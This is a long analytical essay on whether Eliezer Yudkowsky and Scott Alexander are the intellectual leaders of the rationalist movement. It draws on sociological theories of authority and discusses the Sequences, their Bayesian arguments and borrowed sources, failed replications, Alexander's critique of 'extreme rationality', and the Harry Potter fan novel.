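# Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander as Intellectual Leaders of the Rationalist Movement

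## The movement, its two main writers and what leading it would mean

The rationalist movement is a community of readers and writers who try to reason more accurately and act more effectively, drawing on psychology, probability theory and the theory of knowledge. It grew up in the late 2000s around a handful of blogs. Its members have mainly met online at the forum LessWrong and the blog Slate Star Codex (SSC), whose successor is Astral Codex Ten (ACX). Offline, the movement is strongest in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many members live in shared houses. It overlaps heavily with the field of AI safety and with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. Because of its name, it can be confused with the philosophical rationalism of Descartes and Leibniz, who thought that reason could yield knowledge of the world without experience. The bloggers are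 interested in nearly the opposite question of how much a given piece of evidence should change one's mind.

People who describe the movement usually name two writers as its intellectual leaders: Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, and Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex and now writes Astral Codex Ten. The *Rationality community* page on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, describes the movement as "heavily influenced by the writings of" the two men. Few people would dispute that influence, but it is harder to say whether it amounts to leadership, because the movement has no elections or official posts.

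### Two senses of rationality

Yudkowsky defined the movement's central word in *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?*. He posted the essay in March 2009, within two weeks of LessWrong's opening to contributors, and later revised it for a book. He gives "rationality" two meanings. Epistemic rationality is "systematically improving the accuracy of your beliefs", which he compares to drawing a map that matches the territory. Instrumental rationality is "systematically achieving your values". He sometimes shortens this to "winning", but adds that a person's values can include the welfare of other people.

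Each sense has a formal standard. For beliefs it is probability theory, which Yudkowsky illustrates with a well-known finding from experimental psychology. People sometimes rate "Bill is an accountant who plays jazz" as more probable than "Bill plays jazz". If A is "Bill plays jazz" and B is "Bill is an accountant", then A holds whenever A and B both hold, so P(A) ≥ P(A,B), and the judgment is wrong whatever Bill is like. For actions the standard is decision theory, in which one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability given the action, adds up the products, and chooses the action with the largest sum. Yudkowsky calls beliefs and decisions that meet these standards "Bayesian", after Thomas Bayes, whose theorem gives the rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

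Nobody can carry out such calculations for most real problems. Yudkowsky concedes this in the same essay and gives it as the reason for having a website rather than a single page of axioms. People also need a practical craft, which includes learning their own flaws, not deceiving themselves and getting into an emotional state fit to face the truth. This matters for leadership because, although nobody owns probability theory, somebody has to work out what the craft consists of. Whoever writes it down first and most readably has a good chance of shaping what everyone else means by it.

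### Yudkowsky and Alexander

Yudkowsky comes from a Modern Orthodox Jewish family in Chicago. Chronic illness took him out of school in the eighth grade, and he taught himself instead of attending high school or college. In July 2000, aged 20, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he began writing about rationality after being disappointed with an earlier mailing list of his. By that account, he found that people there could not think in ways he considered obvious, and he failed to teach them Bayes' theorem. He went back to AI, made less progress than he wanted, and concluded that he first had to train the people who would do the research. He was 29 when he started LessWrong. In 2025 he and his MIRI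 colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller about superhuman AI.

Alexander is a psychiatrist who published under his first and middle names. According to the EA Forum's page on LessWrong, he became a regular contributor shortly after the site opened. He was one of its most popular writers before he started SSC, where he wrote about medicine, politics and much else. He founded neither LessWrong nor MIRI, and he had a profession outside the movement. If he is a leader, he became one by writing essays that people chose to read, so his case is a better test than Yudkowsky's of whether writing alone can make someone a leader.

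The main events, most of which Issa Rice dates in the *Timeline of the rationality community*, run as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2000 | Yudkowsky founds the nonprofit that later becomes MIRI |
| November 2006 | The group blog Overcoming Bias opens, with the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky as its main writers |
| February–March 2009 | Yudkowsky starts LessWrong, with his Overcoming Bias essays as its first content |
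| 28 February 2010 | Yudkowsky publishes the first chapter of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), a fan-fiction novel |
| 2012 | The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning in workshops, takes its name |
| 13 February 2013 | Alexander publishes the first post on SSC |
| 2015 | HPMOR ends on 14 March; MIRI publishes Yudkowsky's linked essays on reasoning, the Sequences, as a book |
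| 2017–2018 | A new team rebuilds LessWrong; the open beta starts on 20 September 2017 |
| 21 January 2021 | Alexander opens ACX |

Sources differ slightly on when LessWrong started. Rice dates it to February 2009 and the EA Forum to early March. Both are defensible, since a test version was live on 26 February and users could post from 5 March.

Yudkowsky and Alexander may have led the movement more in succession than side by side. Yudkowsky wrote most of the Sequences between 2006 and 2009. Alexander started his blog in 2013, the last year of LessWrong's peak according to the site's history, when many core members were drifting away. *A Brief History of LessWrong* records a steady decline through 2015 and 2016, which ended only when a team under Oliver Habryka took over the site. The sources disagree about what Yudkowsky turned to around 2013. It was fiction according to the EA Forum and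 AI research according to LessWrong's history.

### Leading without offices

Sociologists have several ways of describing people who direct a group without holding a post in it. The oldest comes from Max Weber (1922), who in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* reserved the word "authority" for cases where a group will probably obey a person's commands because they are commands. He expressly excluded influence that rests on some other superiority, such as skill "in discussion". By that standard, a blogger who persuades a hundred thousand readers has great influence but no authority. Weber allowed that the line blurs in practice, and he thought that even the position of a salon can come close to domination.

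Weber sorted legitimate authority into three pure types, according to why people accept it. Legal authority attaches to an office under rules, traditional authority to a person whom custom has put in charge, and charismatic authority to an individual whom followers regard as exceptional. Only charismatic authority could fit a blogger with no office or inherited position. For Weber, this authority depends decisively on recognition by followers, rather than on charisma in the everyday sense of magnetism. *Charisma disenchanted (2013)* argues from a close reading of Weber that charismatic authority is a status that comes more from that recognition than from any quality of the leader. The evidence for it is therefore in what readers do when a writer is wrong or absent.

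Some of Weber's other marks of charisma are too common to be good evidence of it. A charismatic movement depends on voluntary gifts, and MIRI has depended on donations, but so do many ordinary charities. Two other marks are more useful. Followers of a charismatic leader treat recognizing the leader's authority as a duty, so they see a doubter as at fault and not merely mistaken. That authority also tends to disappear if the leader goes too long without success, especially if the followers stop benefiting.

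Yudkowsky's stated view contradicts this. He writes that he values probability theory because he expects it to bring beliefs closer to the truth, not because it is "the holy word handed down from Laplace". Weber's prophet takes the opposite position: "It is written . . . , but I say unto you". But a stated principle is weak evidence about practice, because people can defer to a man even when he tells them not to.

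Randall Collins, an American sociologist who has compared networks of philosophers across Western and Asian history, explains intellectual fame by the scarcity of attention. In *On the Acrimoniousness of Intellectual Disputes*, Collins (2002) calls his main finding the "law of small numbers". A creative period has at least two rival positions, usually three or more and rarely as many as six, because people in a field cannot follow more at once. He has since restated the rule on his blog as three to six networks that link one generation's creative figures to the next. Within a school, too, only a few people become central. Several of Edmund Husserl's followers seemed promising in the early 1920s, but Martin Heidegger ended up with most of the fame. Arthur Schopenhauer attracted almost no notice when he lectured at Berlin in 1820, because Hegel and the other Idealists already had the field's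 attention. He gained recognition in the 1850s, after opinion had turned against Hegel.

On this account, any lively field should have a couple of dominant names, so the prominence of Yudkowsky and Alexander is poor evidence that the rationalist movement needed these two in particular. If the position matters more than the person, a successor should also move in when its holder withdraws. But Collins does not treat the holders as interchangeable once they are in place. Attention gives them energy and confidence, and the greatest eminence goes to those who raise the standards of argument and open up questions for others to work on. His point about individuals at the centre applies to the rationalists better than his numbers do, because he counts rival schools that reproduce themselves over generations, and the rationalist movement is one school about twenty years old.

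Other sociologists focus more on organisation than on stars. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, treat such movements as collective efforts to pursue a programme of thought against resistance from other intellectuals. They offer four propositions. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people are unhappy with the prevailing ideas. It is more likely to succeed if it has access to resources like funding, jobs and prestige, if its members have places to meet potential recruits repeatedly, and if they frame their ideas to suit the concerns of the people they want to win over. Rationalists knew this work. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, interviewed Frickel about it. In the interview, published as Muehlhauser (2014), *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Frickel rejects the belief that the best new ideas drive science and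 says that the ideas that win are those whose champions build networks and alliances.

The proposition about high-status complainers only partly fits the rationalists. Yudkowsky had no academic standing, but Overcoming Bias had some. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute sponsored it, and an early list of 21 contributors includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Justin Wolfers. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) makes the more general objection that the theory is a set of generalisations about favourable conditions, with little on how particular institutions and networks produce a result. That seems right, and it limits what anyone can prove with the theory. The theory is useful here mainly as a reminder that a movement may owe its survival to people whom a list of famous authors leaves out, such as those who run the workshops, meetups and servers.

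Research on newspapers describes another kind of influence. McCombs and Shaw, whose original study dealt with the 1968 American presidential campaign, argued that readers judge how much an issue matters partly from the length and position of a story. Editors may thus determine what a campaign is about, which is different from determining how people vote. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) reviewed scores of later studies and called the evidence mixed but favourable on the whole. The issues the media stress tend to be the ones the public thinks important, and media coverage is often a cause. The effect is clearest for matters outside most people's own experience, such as foreign policy. Alexander's blog resembles a newspaper with a single editor, whereas LessWrong's readers set part of their own agenda, because their votes (the site's score is called karma) help to decide which posts other readers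 see.

### The usual claim and the six roles

Written out as an argument, the case for calling Yudkowsky and Alexander the leaders has three premises.

1. Members of the movement share a body of texts.
2. Yudkowsky and Alexander wrote most of it.
3. What those two take up, others discuss.

Therefore the two of them lead the movement.

Reading an author does not by itself make him a leader, since generations of students learned economics from Paul Samuelson's textbook without becoming his followers. The argument therefore needs a further premise, usually unstated, that reading these authors and discussing their topics changes what members do or believe enough to count as leadership.

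The claim can also be circular. If "the rationalist movement" means the people who gathered around LessWrong and SSC, and the EA Forum's description comes close to that, then members know the two men's writing more or less by definition. Support for the claim has to come from facts that could have turned out otherwise, such as how many regular users never read the essays, how many arrived by some other route, and whether the discussion carried on when the writer stopped.

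"Leader" can mean at least six things here, and each needs its own evidence. The simplest meaning is founder, which records of who started and ran the sites can establish. A person's claim to be a founder would be weaker if a community already existed and would have gathered anyway. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, Hanson started Overcoming Bias, and Alexander founded only his own blogs. Founding is not one of the three premises, but it bears on the one about authorship. Newcomers may have found Yudkowsky's essays simply because he stocked the new forum with them.

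An author of the shared canon writes the texts that members expect one another to know and can refer to without explanation. Checking whether someone fills this role tests the premises about shared texts and who wrote them. The best evidence is what people report having read, notably in the LessWrong census, a voluntary survey of the site's readers run in most years since 2009. Other evidence includes the vocabulary that members use without explaining it and the names on the posts they cite. The claim would fail if most regular users had read little of the Sequences, or if other people wrote most of what they cite. It would still hold if the ideas were second-hand. Yudkowsky borrowed the jazz-playing accountant from psychologists, but a reader who first met the example in his essay still got it from him.

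To judge whether either writer was a recruiter for the movement, we need to know how members found it, whether through HPMOR or an essay, or through a friend, a search engine or someone else's blog. The answers also help test the premise about shared texts, since people who came through friends may go to the same parties without having read the same things. Surveys on this are biased because they reach people who stayed and miss readers whom the same texts put off.

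Rules are more complicated because people can set them by command or by persuasion. Whoever runs a forum can delete posts or ban users, which is close to authority in Weber's sense. On LessWrong, that power passed in 2017 to Habryka's team, who hold it as administrators and not as admired authors. An essayist can only propose norms of argument and hope that they catch on. If members cite those norms against one another, follow them even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, and apply them to Yudkowsky and Alexander too, that would be good evidence that the norms took hold. A norm that everyone praises but drops in the first heated dispute has not taken hold. Such evidence bears on the unstated premise that reading someone leads people to act differently.

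Agenda-setting is influence over which questions a group discusses, not over its conclusions. The order of events matters most in judging it. If the same topic fills Alexander's blog and LessWrong's front page in one month, he may have started the discussion or joined it. If a topic was rare before an essay by Yudkowsky or Alexander and common after it, and no outside event explains the change, that supports the premise that others discuss what the two take up. Essays that prompted little discussion count against the premise, and so do large topics that neither man began.

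The last kind of leader is an authority to whom others defer, meaning that they accept a claim because of who made it rather than because of the argument for it. This is the strongest thing that "leader" could mean, and the hardest to detect. Agreement does not establish deference, because people who already shared Yudkowsky's worries about AI had more reason to join his forum, and others may have weighed his arguments and found them good. Some trust in a person with a good record is also reasonable by the movement's own standards, since a record is evidence. A better sign of deference would be readers who accept a claim from Yudkowsky or Alexander that they would reject from a stranger with the same argument, or critics who lose standing because they dissent. If well-known members publicly contradict either man on the subjects he cares about most and lose nothing by it, the charge of deference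 is doubtful even if all three premises of the usual argument are true.

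## Yudkowsky's Sequences as a shared canon

Yudkowsky's best claim to lead the movement is the Sequences, his linked essays on reasoning. The people who run LessWrong describe them to newcomers as the site's "foundational texts". A canon can be influential and still be wrong, so we need to check both whether later writers rely on these essays and whether the essays are correct.

### From daily posts to a book

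Yudkowsky started blogging daily because he wrote papers slowly. In *Why I'm Blooking* (2007), he explained that a single paper took him four months of full-time work, though he could write most emails about as fast as he could type. He suspected that papers took so long partly because he kept rereading and adjusting what he had already written. In August 2007 he resolved to publish a post every day on Overcoming Bias. He tried to finish each one within one to three hours and hoped to edit them into a book later. By his own account in *Overcoming Bias* (2008, since updated), a page on his website, he kept this up until May 2009 and drew around 250,000 page views a month.

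Yudkowsky posted daily and could not argue everything from the beginning each time, so he linked back to earlier posts and built on their conclusions. He called the material "heavily interdependent", suggested reading it in chronological order and supplied a graph of which posts depended on which. A visitor who followed a link to one essay might need to read several others before it made sense, but anyone who persisted learned a whole system in Yudkowsky's own terms.

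Readers then did much to turn the posts into a canon. They sorted the posts into named sequences on a wiki. An index on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's companion site for technical AI research, includes a large sequence on changing one's mind that contains eight smaller ones. Readers also revisited the old essays one at a time in a series called *SEQ RERUN*, with a summary and a new discussion for each.

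In 2015 the essays became an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, edited by Rob Bensinger of MIRI. According to his announcement, *Rationality* (2015), it contained 333 essays from the blogs, arranged in 26 sequences lettered A to Z, and five from Yudkowsky's website. One of the most common complaints about the old version was that it had no default order, and Bensinger compared its structure to a "complicated, looping web". The ebook ran to about 600,000 words, roughly the length of *War and Peace*, but contained a little under half of what Yudkowsky had written on the two blogs in those years.

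According to MIRI's *Announcing a new edition of “Rationality”* (2018), later editors rewrote the opening sequence for new readers in the 2018 print edition and cared less about fidelity to the blog posts, because many readers had asked for that. Two of the six planned volumes came out. About three years later, a reader asked about the other four in the comments on *New edition of “Rationality”* (2018), and the LessWrong team replied that they might appear in the next year, "Or, maybe, never."

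LessWrong still recommends the whole collection to all its users, but it now sends newcomers first to the *Sequences Highlights*, 50 essays that take about eight hours to read. A reader also compiled a summary, *Rationality: Abridged*, meant to serve as a "common reference point". These versions show that people other than Yudkowsky have repeatedly thought the essays worth editing, but the evidence on how many members have read them has to come from the surveys.

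### The main arguments

One of the best-known essays is "Making Beliefs Pay Rent", from July 2007. The organisers of a LessWrong meetup on the essay described it as among the most used lessons in the Sequences. Yudkowsky begins with the puzzle of whether a tree that falls with nobody nearby makes a sound. One person says it does, because the air vibrates, and another says it doesn't, because no brain processes any sound. Both would expect the same result from a recorder or any other instrument left beside the tree, so they don't disagree about what happened in the forest.

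A belief "pays rent" if its holder can use it to work out what to expect and, better still, what not to expect. It can concern things that nobody sees, such as gravitational acceleration. If that is 9.8 metres per second squared, a bowling ball dropped from a 120-metre building should crash about five seconds later. The chemists who thought that phlogiston caused fire could fit their theory to any fire afterwards, but they could not use it to make predictions. Yudkowsky also invents a novelist, Wulky Wilkinsen, whom professors call "retropositional" because his books exhibit "alienated resublimation". A student can learn to repeat this in an exam without knowing what to expect from the books.

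A reader objected at the time that this was verificationism, the doctrine that a claim's meaning or truth consists in the observations it predicts, which philosophers had largely abandoned. Yudkowsky replied that he took truth to be correspondence with reality. In his view, a belief with no observable consequences may well be true, but nobody could have evidence for it or any reason to pick it out from the far larger number of false beliefs of the same kind. That answers the charge about truth but leaves some difficulty over pure mathematics, which readers argued about for years. Defenders said that a theorem does pay rent, since you can use it to predict what you will find wherever its assumptions hold.

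The reply relies on Yudkowsky's image of beliefs as a map of a territory, which runs through all the essays. He took it from Alfred Korzybski, who founded a training programme called General Semantics in the 1930s. *Rifts in Rationality*, a review of the book in The New Rambler, describes a runner who finds a mountain on the route and tries to speed up the journey by erasing it from the map. Many people do something similar when they ignore an unwelcome diagnosis or a failing project. By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky argues that a phenomenon seems mysterious because of what the observer doesn't know, so calling it mysterious doesn't explain it.

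Many of the essays are about how people come to hold false beliefs. In "Positive Bias", Yudkowsky describes an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason in which subjects are told that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obey a rule and try to discover it by proposing other triplets. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" tends to propose 8, 10, 12, hears that it fits, and grows confident. The real rule is any three numbers in ascending order, which the subject could have found out by trying a triplet that broke the suspected rule. "Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation" describes how people stop looking when they like the first answer and decide that the question needs more research when they don't. The conclusion then depends on what the person wanted, even though each piece of evidence may be sound.

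Yudkowsky argues that words can mislead in a similar way. In the sequence "A Human's Guide to Words" he imagines a factory worker who sorts blue, furry, egg-shaped objects, called bleggs, from red, smooth cubes, called rubes. Then a purple egg comes down the line. The worker can measure its colour, shape and texture and still feel unsure whether it is *really* a blegg. Yudkowsky thinks any remaining question is a practical one, such as whether the egg contains the metal that bleggs usually contain, and that the worker should ask it directly. Similarly, the two people arguing about the falling tree would no longer disagree if they replaced the word "sound" with "vibrations in the air" or "an experience of hearing".

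### The mammography problem

Yudkowsky uses Bayes' theorem as the standard for how far evidence should change a belief. He explained it in *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem*, which he wrote before he began blogging and Bensinger included in the book. The central example is a problem that earlier researchers had given to doctors. Of women aged forty who take part in routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of the women with cancer and for 9.6% of the women without it. The task is to work out how likely it is that a woman with a positive result has cancer.

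Most doctors in the studies put the figure between 70% and 80%, and only about 15% of doctors got it right. To find the answer, imagine 10,000 women. A hundred have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 who don't have cancer, about 950 also test positive. So 80 of the 1,030 women with positive results have cancer, which is 7.8%. As a formula:

P(cancer | positive) = (0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99) ≈ 0.078

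The doctors mistakenly replaced the original 1% with the 80%. Yudkowsky teaches that evidence instead "slides" the old probability up or down, and how far depends on how much more likely the result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here the ratio is 80 to 9.6, or 25 to 3. The odds of cancer start at 1 to 99, and multiplying the two gives 25 to 297, which is 7.8% again. If the woman then tests positive on an independent test that detects 90% of cancers and gives false positives for 5% of healthy women, the odds rise 18-fold and the probability reaches about 60%.

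From this he derives a further rule, conservation of expected evidence. If a positive result would raise the probability, a negative one must lower it. In this example, a negative mammogram lowers the chance of cancer from 1% to about 0.2%. About 10% of women test positive and 90% negative, and the average of 7.8% and 0.2%, weighted in those proportions, is the original 1%. A test that could support a theory must therefore also be able to count against it. Yudkowsky uses this to explain what was right in Karl Popper's view that science advances by refuting theories. A result that would be very unlikely if a theory were true can count very strongly against it, whereas a successful prediction counts for less, because rival theories may have predicted the same thing. But he thinks Popper was wrong to deny that evidence can confirm a theory.

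The arithmetic is correct, and explaining it clearly was useful, but applying the theorem outside medicine is more debatable. Medical studies can supply all three numbers in the mammography problem, so everyone who accepts the data should arrive at 7.8%. Yudkowsky also treats probability as a measure of how certain someone is, so people can assign probabilities to events that happen only once. For many such events, nobody has measured a starting figure. Two people can then apply the theorem correctly, reach very different answers, and both feel that they have been rigorous.

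The essay is also written as a mock initiation. Early on, Yudkowsky promises the reader, "Soon you will be one of us", and at the end he welcomes them to the "Bayesian Conspiracy". The joke gives readers who have worked through the algebra a reason to feel they have joined a group.

### From human error to other minds

Yudkowsky came to rationality from AI, and one line of argument in the Sequences returns to that subject. If human judgment goes wrong in consistent ways, it is the product of a particular mechanism, which natural selection built. Natural selection also shaped what humans want. In "Thou Art Godshatter" Yudkowsky argues that evolution, which selected only for reproduction, left people valuing many separate things for their own sake, including friendship, beauty and novelty. No single principle sums them up. A mind with a different origin, however intelligent, would have no reason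 to share our errors or our values. People who assume that it would are mistaking a feature of their own minds for a feature of minds in general.

He made the point with a fable about creatures who care above all about heaping pebbles correctly. They accept heaps of some sizes and go to war over others, and the reader gradually realises that the correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles. The creatures are confident that any sufficiently intelligent machine would build correct heaps too.

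Members can refer to the Sequences without explanation, as the response to Bensinger's announcement of the book illustrates. The first reader to comment complained that the cover, which showed a pile of stones, was "incorrect" and told anyone who was puzzled to read essay 268. Others disputed whether there were nine stones or ten, neither of which is prime. One of them had laughed out loud at the office and had nobody there to share the joke with.

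### The vocabulary

The Sequences gave readers a large stock of terms. Some of them were Yudkowsky's own coinages and some were borrowed.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Paying rent | Of a belief: telling its holder what to expect |
| Updating | Changing a probability in response to evidence |
| Belief in belief | Thinking it good to believe something, and mistaking that for believing it |
| Motivated stopping | Ending an inquiry because the current answer is welcome |
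| Happy death spiral | A loop in which admiring an idea makes people accept more praise of it, which makes them admire it more |
| Bayesian judo | Getting someone to state what their belief predicts, then holding them to it |
| Godshatter | The many separate things that humans value as a result of evolution |
| *Tsuyoku naritai* | "I want to become stronger", a Japanese phrase for the wish to keep improving |

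Another was the slogan "politics is the mind-killer", which became a rule of conduct. The terms caught on quickly. As early as 2007 a reader thanked Yudkowsky and urged him to "keep on tsuyoku naritaiing". Another reader reported that ideas that had once seemed new, such as beliefs paying rent, had become so familiar that they seemed obvious.

Terms like these save time, but they can also let a writer leave out an argument. In *Extreme Rationality*, Alexander (2009) wrote that he had once expected far too much from rationality training, mainly because of a "Happy Death Spiral". He did not explain the term or describe how his enthusiasm had fed on itself. Readers who knew Yudkowsky's essay on the term could fill in the mechanism and would probably accept the diagnosis, while other readers would learn only that Alexander had been too enthusiastic.

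A less innocent example comes from the comments on Luke Muehlhauser's post *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia* (2012). It concerns Newcomb's problem, a decision theory puzzle that Yudkowsky discusses in the Sequences. You can take only a closed box ("one-boxing") or also take an open box containing a thousand dollars ("two-boxing"). A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it foresaw that you would one-box, and nothing if it foresaw that you would two-box. Yudkowsky favours one-boxing, while most specialists in decision theory favour two-boxing. A commenter called Thrasymachus had complained that LessWrong users treated free will as a solved problem although philosophers were still divided over it. His opponent noted that the same philosophers tended to two-box and asked why he should give their opinion much weight. Thrasymachus replied that a slender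 majority of philosophers does not settle a question, and hinted that people who dismiss the specialists on Newcomb's problem may be overrating themselves. Whoever was right about the puzzle, his opponent had used a label to avoid the philosophers' arguments about free will.

A phrase can also lose its original meaning as it spreads. One later writer on the site took "making beliefs pay rent" to mean that a belief should benefit the person who holds it. That reading would allow a comforting falsehood, which the test in Yudkowsky's essay would rule out because it is about prediction.

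Rationalists aren't unusual in this, since economists also say "moral hazard" to one another without defining it. Some references to Yudkowsky are also ordinary citations. *The Bayesian Mindset*, an essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, explains why a consistent person might act as though maximising expected value. It refers readers to an encyclopedia article for the academic literature and to one of Yudkowsky's articles for the intuitions. Not all the shared vocabulary came from Yudkowsky. Someone replying for MIRI cited "fear of trivial inconveniences" when asked why the book's payment system didn't steer buyers towards a cheaper way of donating. The phrase comes from an essay by Alexander about how small obstacles put people off.

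### How much was borrowed

Muehlhauser wrote his 2012 post because Yudkowsky cited few sources and preferred to work out much of philosophy for himself. Muehlhauser worried that readers would think the essays were more original, and LessWrong's views more eccentric, than they really were. He pointed out that most of the material on biases comes from the research tradition of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The probability theory is in textbooks such as E. T. Jaynes's. Belief in belief comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the treatment of causation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the idea behind making beliefs pay rent from the pragmatist Charles Peirce. Yudkowsky's position on free will is standard compatibilism, the view that free choice and determinism do not conflict.

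In other cases Muehlhauser thought Yudkowsky had unknowingly reinvented something. The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had already published a decision theory with much the same structure as Yudkowsky's "timeless decision theory", which treats a choice as the output of a procedure that others may be able to predict. A commenter replied that Spohn had not found a good argument for why two rational strangers should cooperate in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, and that Yudkowsky's theory had the concepts needed to make one.

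Muehlhauser did not mean to debunk the Sequences. He later added a note that most of their content was probably original, and said they often changed readers more than the corresponding academic work did. That is plausible, though he cited no evidence.

The borrowing does not weaken Yudkowsky's claim to be the canon's author, and the shortage of citations probably strengthened it. A reader who finished an essay and wanted to know more would find many links to Yudkowsky's other essays and few to Kahneman or Jaynes. But the shortage also made the movement harder to explain to outsiders. One meetup organiser commented that when he told newcomers most of the group's ideas came from LessWrong, he imagined about half of them concluding it was a "wacko internet cult". Other commenters advised him to mention Oxford and Kahneman instead.

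### The psychology that failed to replicate

In 2007 Yudkowsky drew on psychology research, which turned out to be risky. When researchers began repeating well-known experiments in the 2010s, many of the results did not hold up. The Reproducibility Project reran 100 psychology studies, and more than 60% of them failed to replicate. Research on priming, the claim that slight cues change later thought or behaviour, fared badly. One supposed effect was that people walk more slowly after reading words associated with old age. Yudkowsky had written an essay on priming, "Priming and Contamination", and according to LessWrong's wiki, early posts on the site referred to findings of this kind.

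Nobody seems to know how much of the Sequences is affected. One user proposed checking every study Yudkowsky cites and set up some of the tools, but reported that nobody had shown interest in contributing. Others argued against bothering, saying that the community doesn't base most of its reasoning on academic papers, that CFAR had adjusted its classes to what seemed to work, and that a "fake framework" can be useful even if false. The user found this too convenient, since Yudkowsky had presented the findings as facts, often surprising ones that ought to change the reader's mind, and people could hardly decide after the failures that the facts had never mattered.

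That criticism seems right about the psychology. It does not affect the probability theory or the argument about words and categories, neither of which depends on experiments. But the psychology supplied much of the reason for thinking that intelligent people needed the training.

Readers have sometimes done this sort of checking themselves. The introduction to the 2018 edition asks whether a shy stranger is more likely to be a librarian or a salesperson. It calls "librarian" a mistake, since the United States has 75 times as many salespeople. A commenter used the canon's own method to object that this does not follow. If shyness were more than 75 times as common among librarians as among salespeople, "librarian" would be correct. The book gave no figures for shyness in either job, which are two of the three quantities the mammography essay uses. The commenter traced the 75 to 1 figure to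 a psychology textbook that gave no source for it, and found that Tversky and Kahneman's original paper did not compare the numbers of the two professions.

### Whether the training made anyone more successful

On 9 April 2009, within weeks of LessWrong's opening, Alexander raised the most damaging objection. His post has 251 points and 281 comments on GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to the site. Yudkowsky had been arguing that rationality should help people win, and that anyone who taught it should also be successful at something else. Alexander thought the benefits of ordinary good sense were obvious, but he asked what people gained from "extreme rationality", meaning the techniques of Overcoming Bias and LessWrong beyond what an intelligent, scientifically literate person already has. He counted benefits like money, status and scientific discovery, but not philosophy, truth or the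 pleasure of thinking clearly.

Alexander found little evidence that studying rationality had practical benefits. When another user had asked people to list its good effects on their lives, only a handful responded, mostly with benefits that were not very practical. Even those reports were suspect, because people who have spent a long time learning something want to believe that it helped. Alexander himself had gained a good deal of mental clarity but almost nothing practical. Historical examples were also discouraging. Korzybski's followers had studied clear thinking at length without producing an unusual number of geniuses, and Isaac Newton did very well with no formal theory of rationality.

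One of Alexander's explanations was akrasia, or failing to do what one has decided to do. If a person lacks willpower, better decisions will not help much. He also thought that people who are foolish about politics or religion often become quite sensible about their own business. Some skills don't come from explicit reasoning, so a pool player does not improve by studying calculus. Luck, looks and social skills matter too. He guessed, without measuring it, that the correlation between extreme rationality and success was closer to 0.1 than to 1. A correlation of 0.1 would mean that differences in training went along with about 1% of the variation in success.

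He proposed that readers tally their conscious decisions and note how often the special techniques might have changed the result. After a few days, his own answer was "almost never." He admitted that the test was crude, because keeping a tally makes people more deliberate than usual.

The first commenter to reply argued that there was still plenty of room for improvement. The commenter pointed out that people spend years training for a career "to make more money" without looking up what it pays or how likely they are to get the job. They also drive too close to the car in front and avoid swimming for fear of sharks. These are good examples of avoidable mistakes, but the commenter did not show that reading the Sequences prevents them. Yudkowsky regarded overcoming akrasia as part of the art of rationality. On that view, Alexander had shown that the art was incomplete rather than useless. LessWrong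 users were still debating the question years later, in posts such as "No Really, Why Aren't Rationalists Winning?" (2018) and "Is Rationalist Self-Improvement Real?" (2019).

By then Yudkowsky had conceded much of the criticism. Introducing the book in February 2015, he listed five large mistakes. The worst was his failure to see that practising this way of thinking is harder than learning the theory. The next was that he had chosen grand, abstract examples remote from readers' lives. He had also written too much about belief and too little about action, and had organised the material badly. He hoped that CFAR's workshops would repair the first mistake. He still thought that the essays had helped a surprising number of people, though not reliably, and that they were "better than nothing".

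The fifth mistake was his tone. In 2009 Yudkowsky had thought it might be useful for some people to show open contempt for ideas such as homeopathy. By 2015 he was more worried about building a community that mocked every unfashionable opinion. He was relieved that his readers had mostly not used his style as an excuse for bullying, and he suggested that part of the credit might belong to Alexander, whom he called nicer than himself.

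## How readers arrived, the Harry Potter novel and the surveys

The Sequences could only influence people who found them, and few people start reading 600,000 words of essays without a reason. Recruitment means introducing people to the movement, while persuasion means getting them to accept its ideas or take part in it. Someone who forwards a link to a friend has recruited the friend, even if the friend is persuaded entirely by an essay they read a year later.

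How people first hear of a movement can differ widely from what gets them involved, as surveys of effective altruists show. In 2019 only 2.5% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism from Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate part of their income, but 25.2% named it as important in getting them involved. Respondents could choose several answers to the second question, which explains some of the difference, though probably not all of it, since they chose fewer than four on average. Recent LessWrong censuses ask, "How did you find out about Less Wrong?", so the answers are evidence only about recruitment to the site.

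### Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality

The most common specific answer to that question is HPMOR, Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. He published it free online in 122 chapters, and it is about as long as the 2015 book of the Sequences. In this version of J. K. Rowling's story, Harry's aunt Petunia has married an Oxford biochemist, and they have raised Harry on science and science fiction. When the letter from Hogwarts arrives, his adoptive parents argue about whether magic exists, and Harry proposes a test. A witch turns into a cat in their living room, and he protests that she has violated the conservation of energy. At school he tries to work out the laws of magic by experiment. He also comes to see death as an enemy that somebody ought to defeat.

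Many of the novel's lessons come directly from the Sequences. On the train to Hogwarts, Harry gives Hermione the 2, 4, 6 problem that Yudkowsky had described in "Positive Bias", which is also the chapter's title. Hermione makes the usual mistake, and readers who guessed the same way discover their own mistake when she does.

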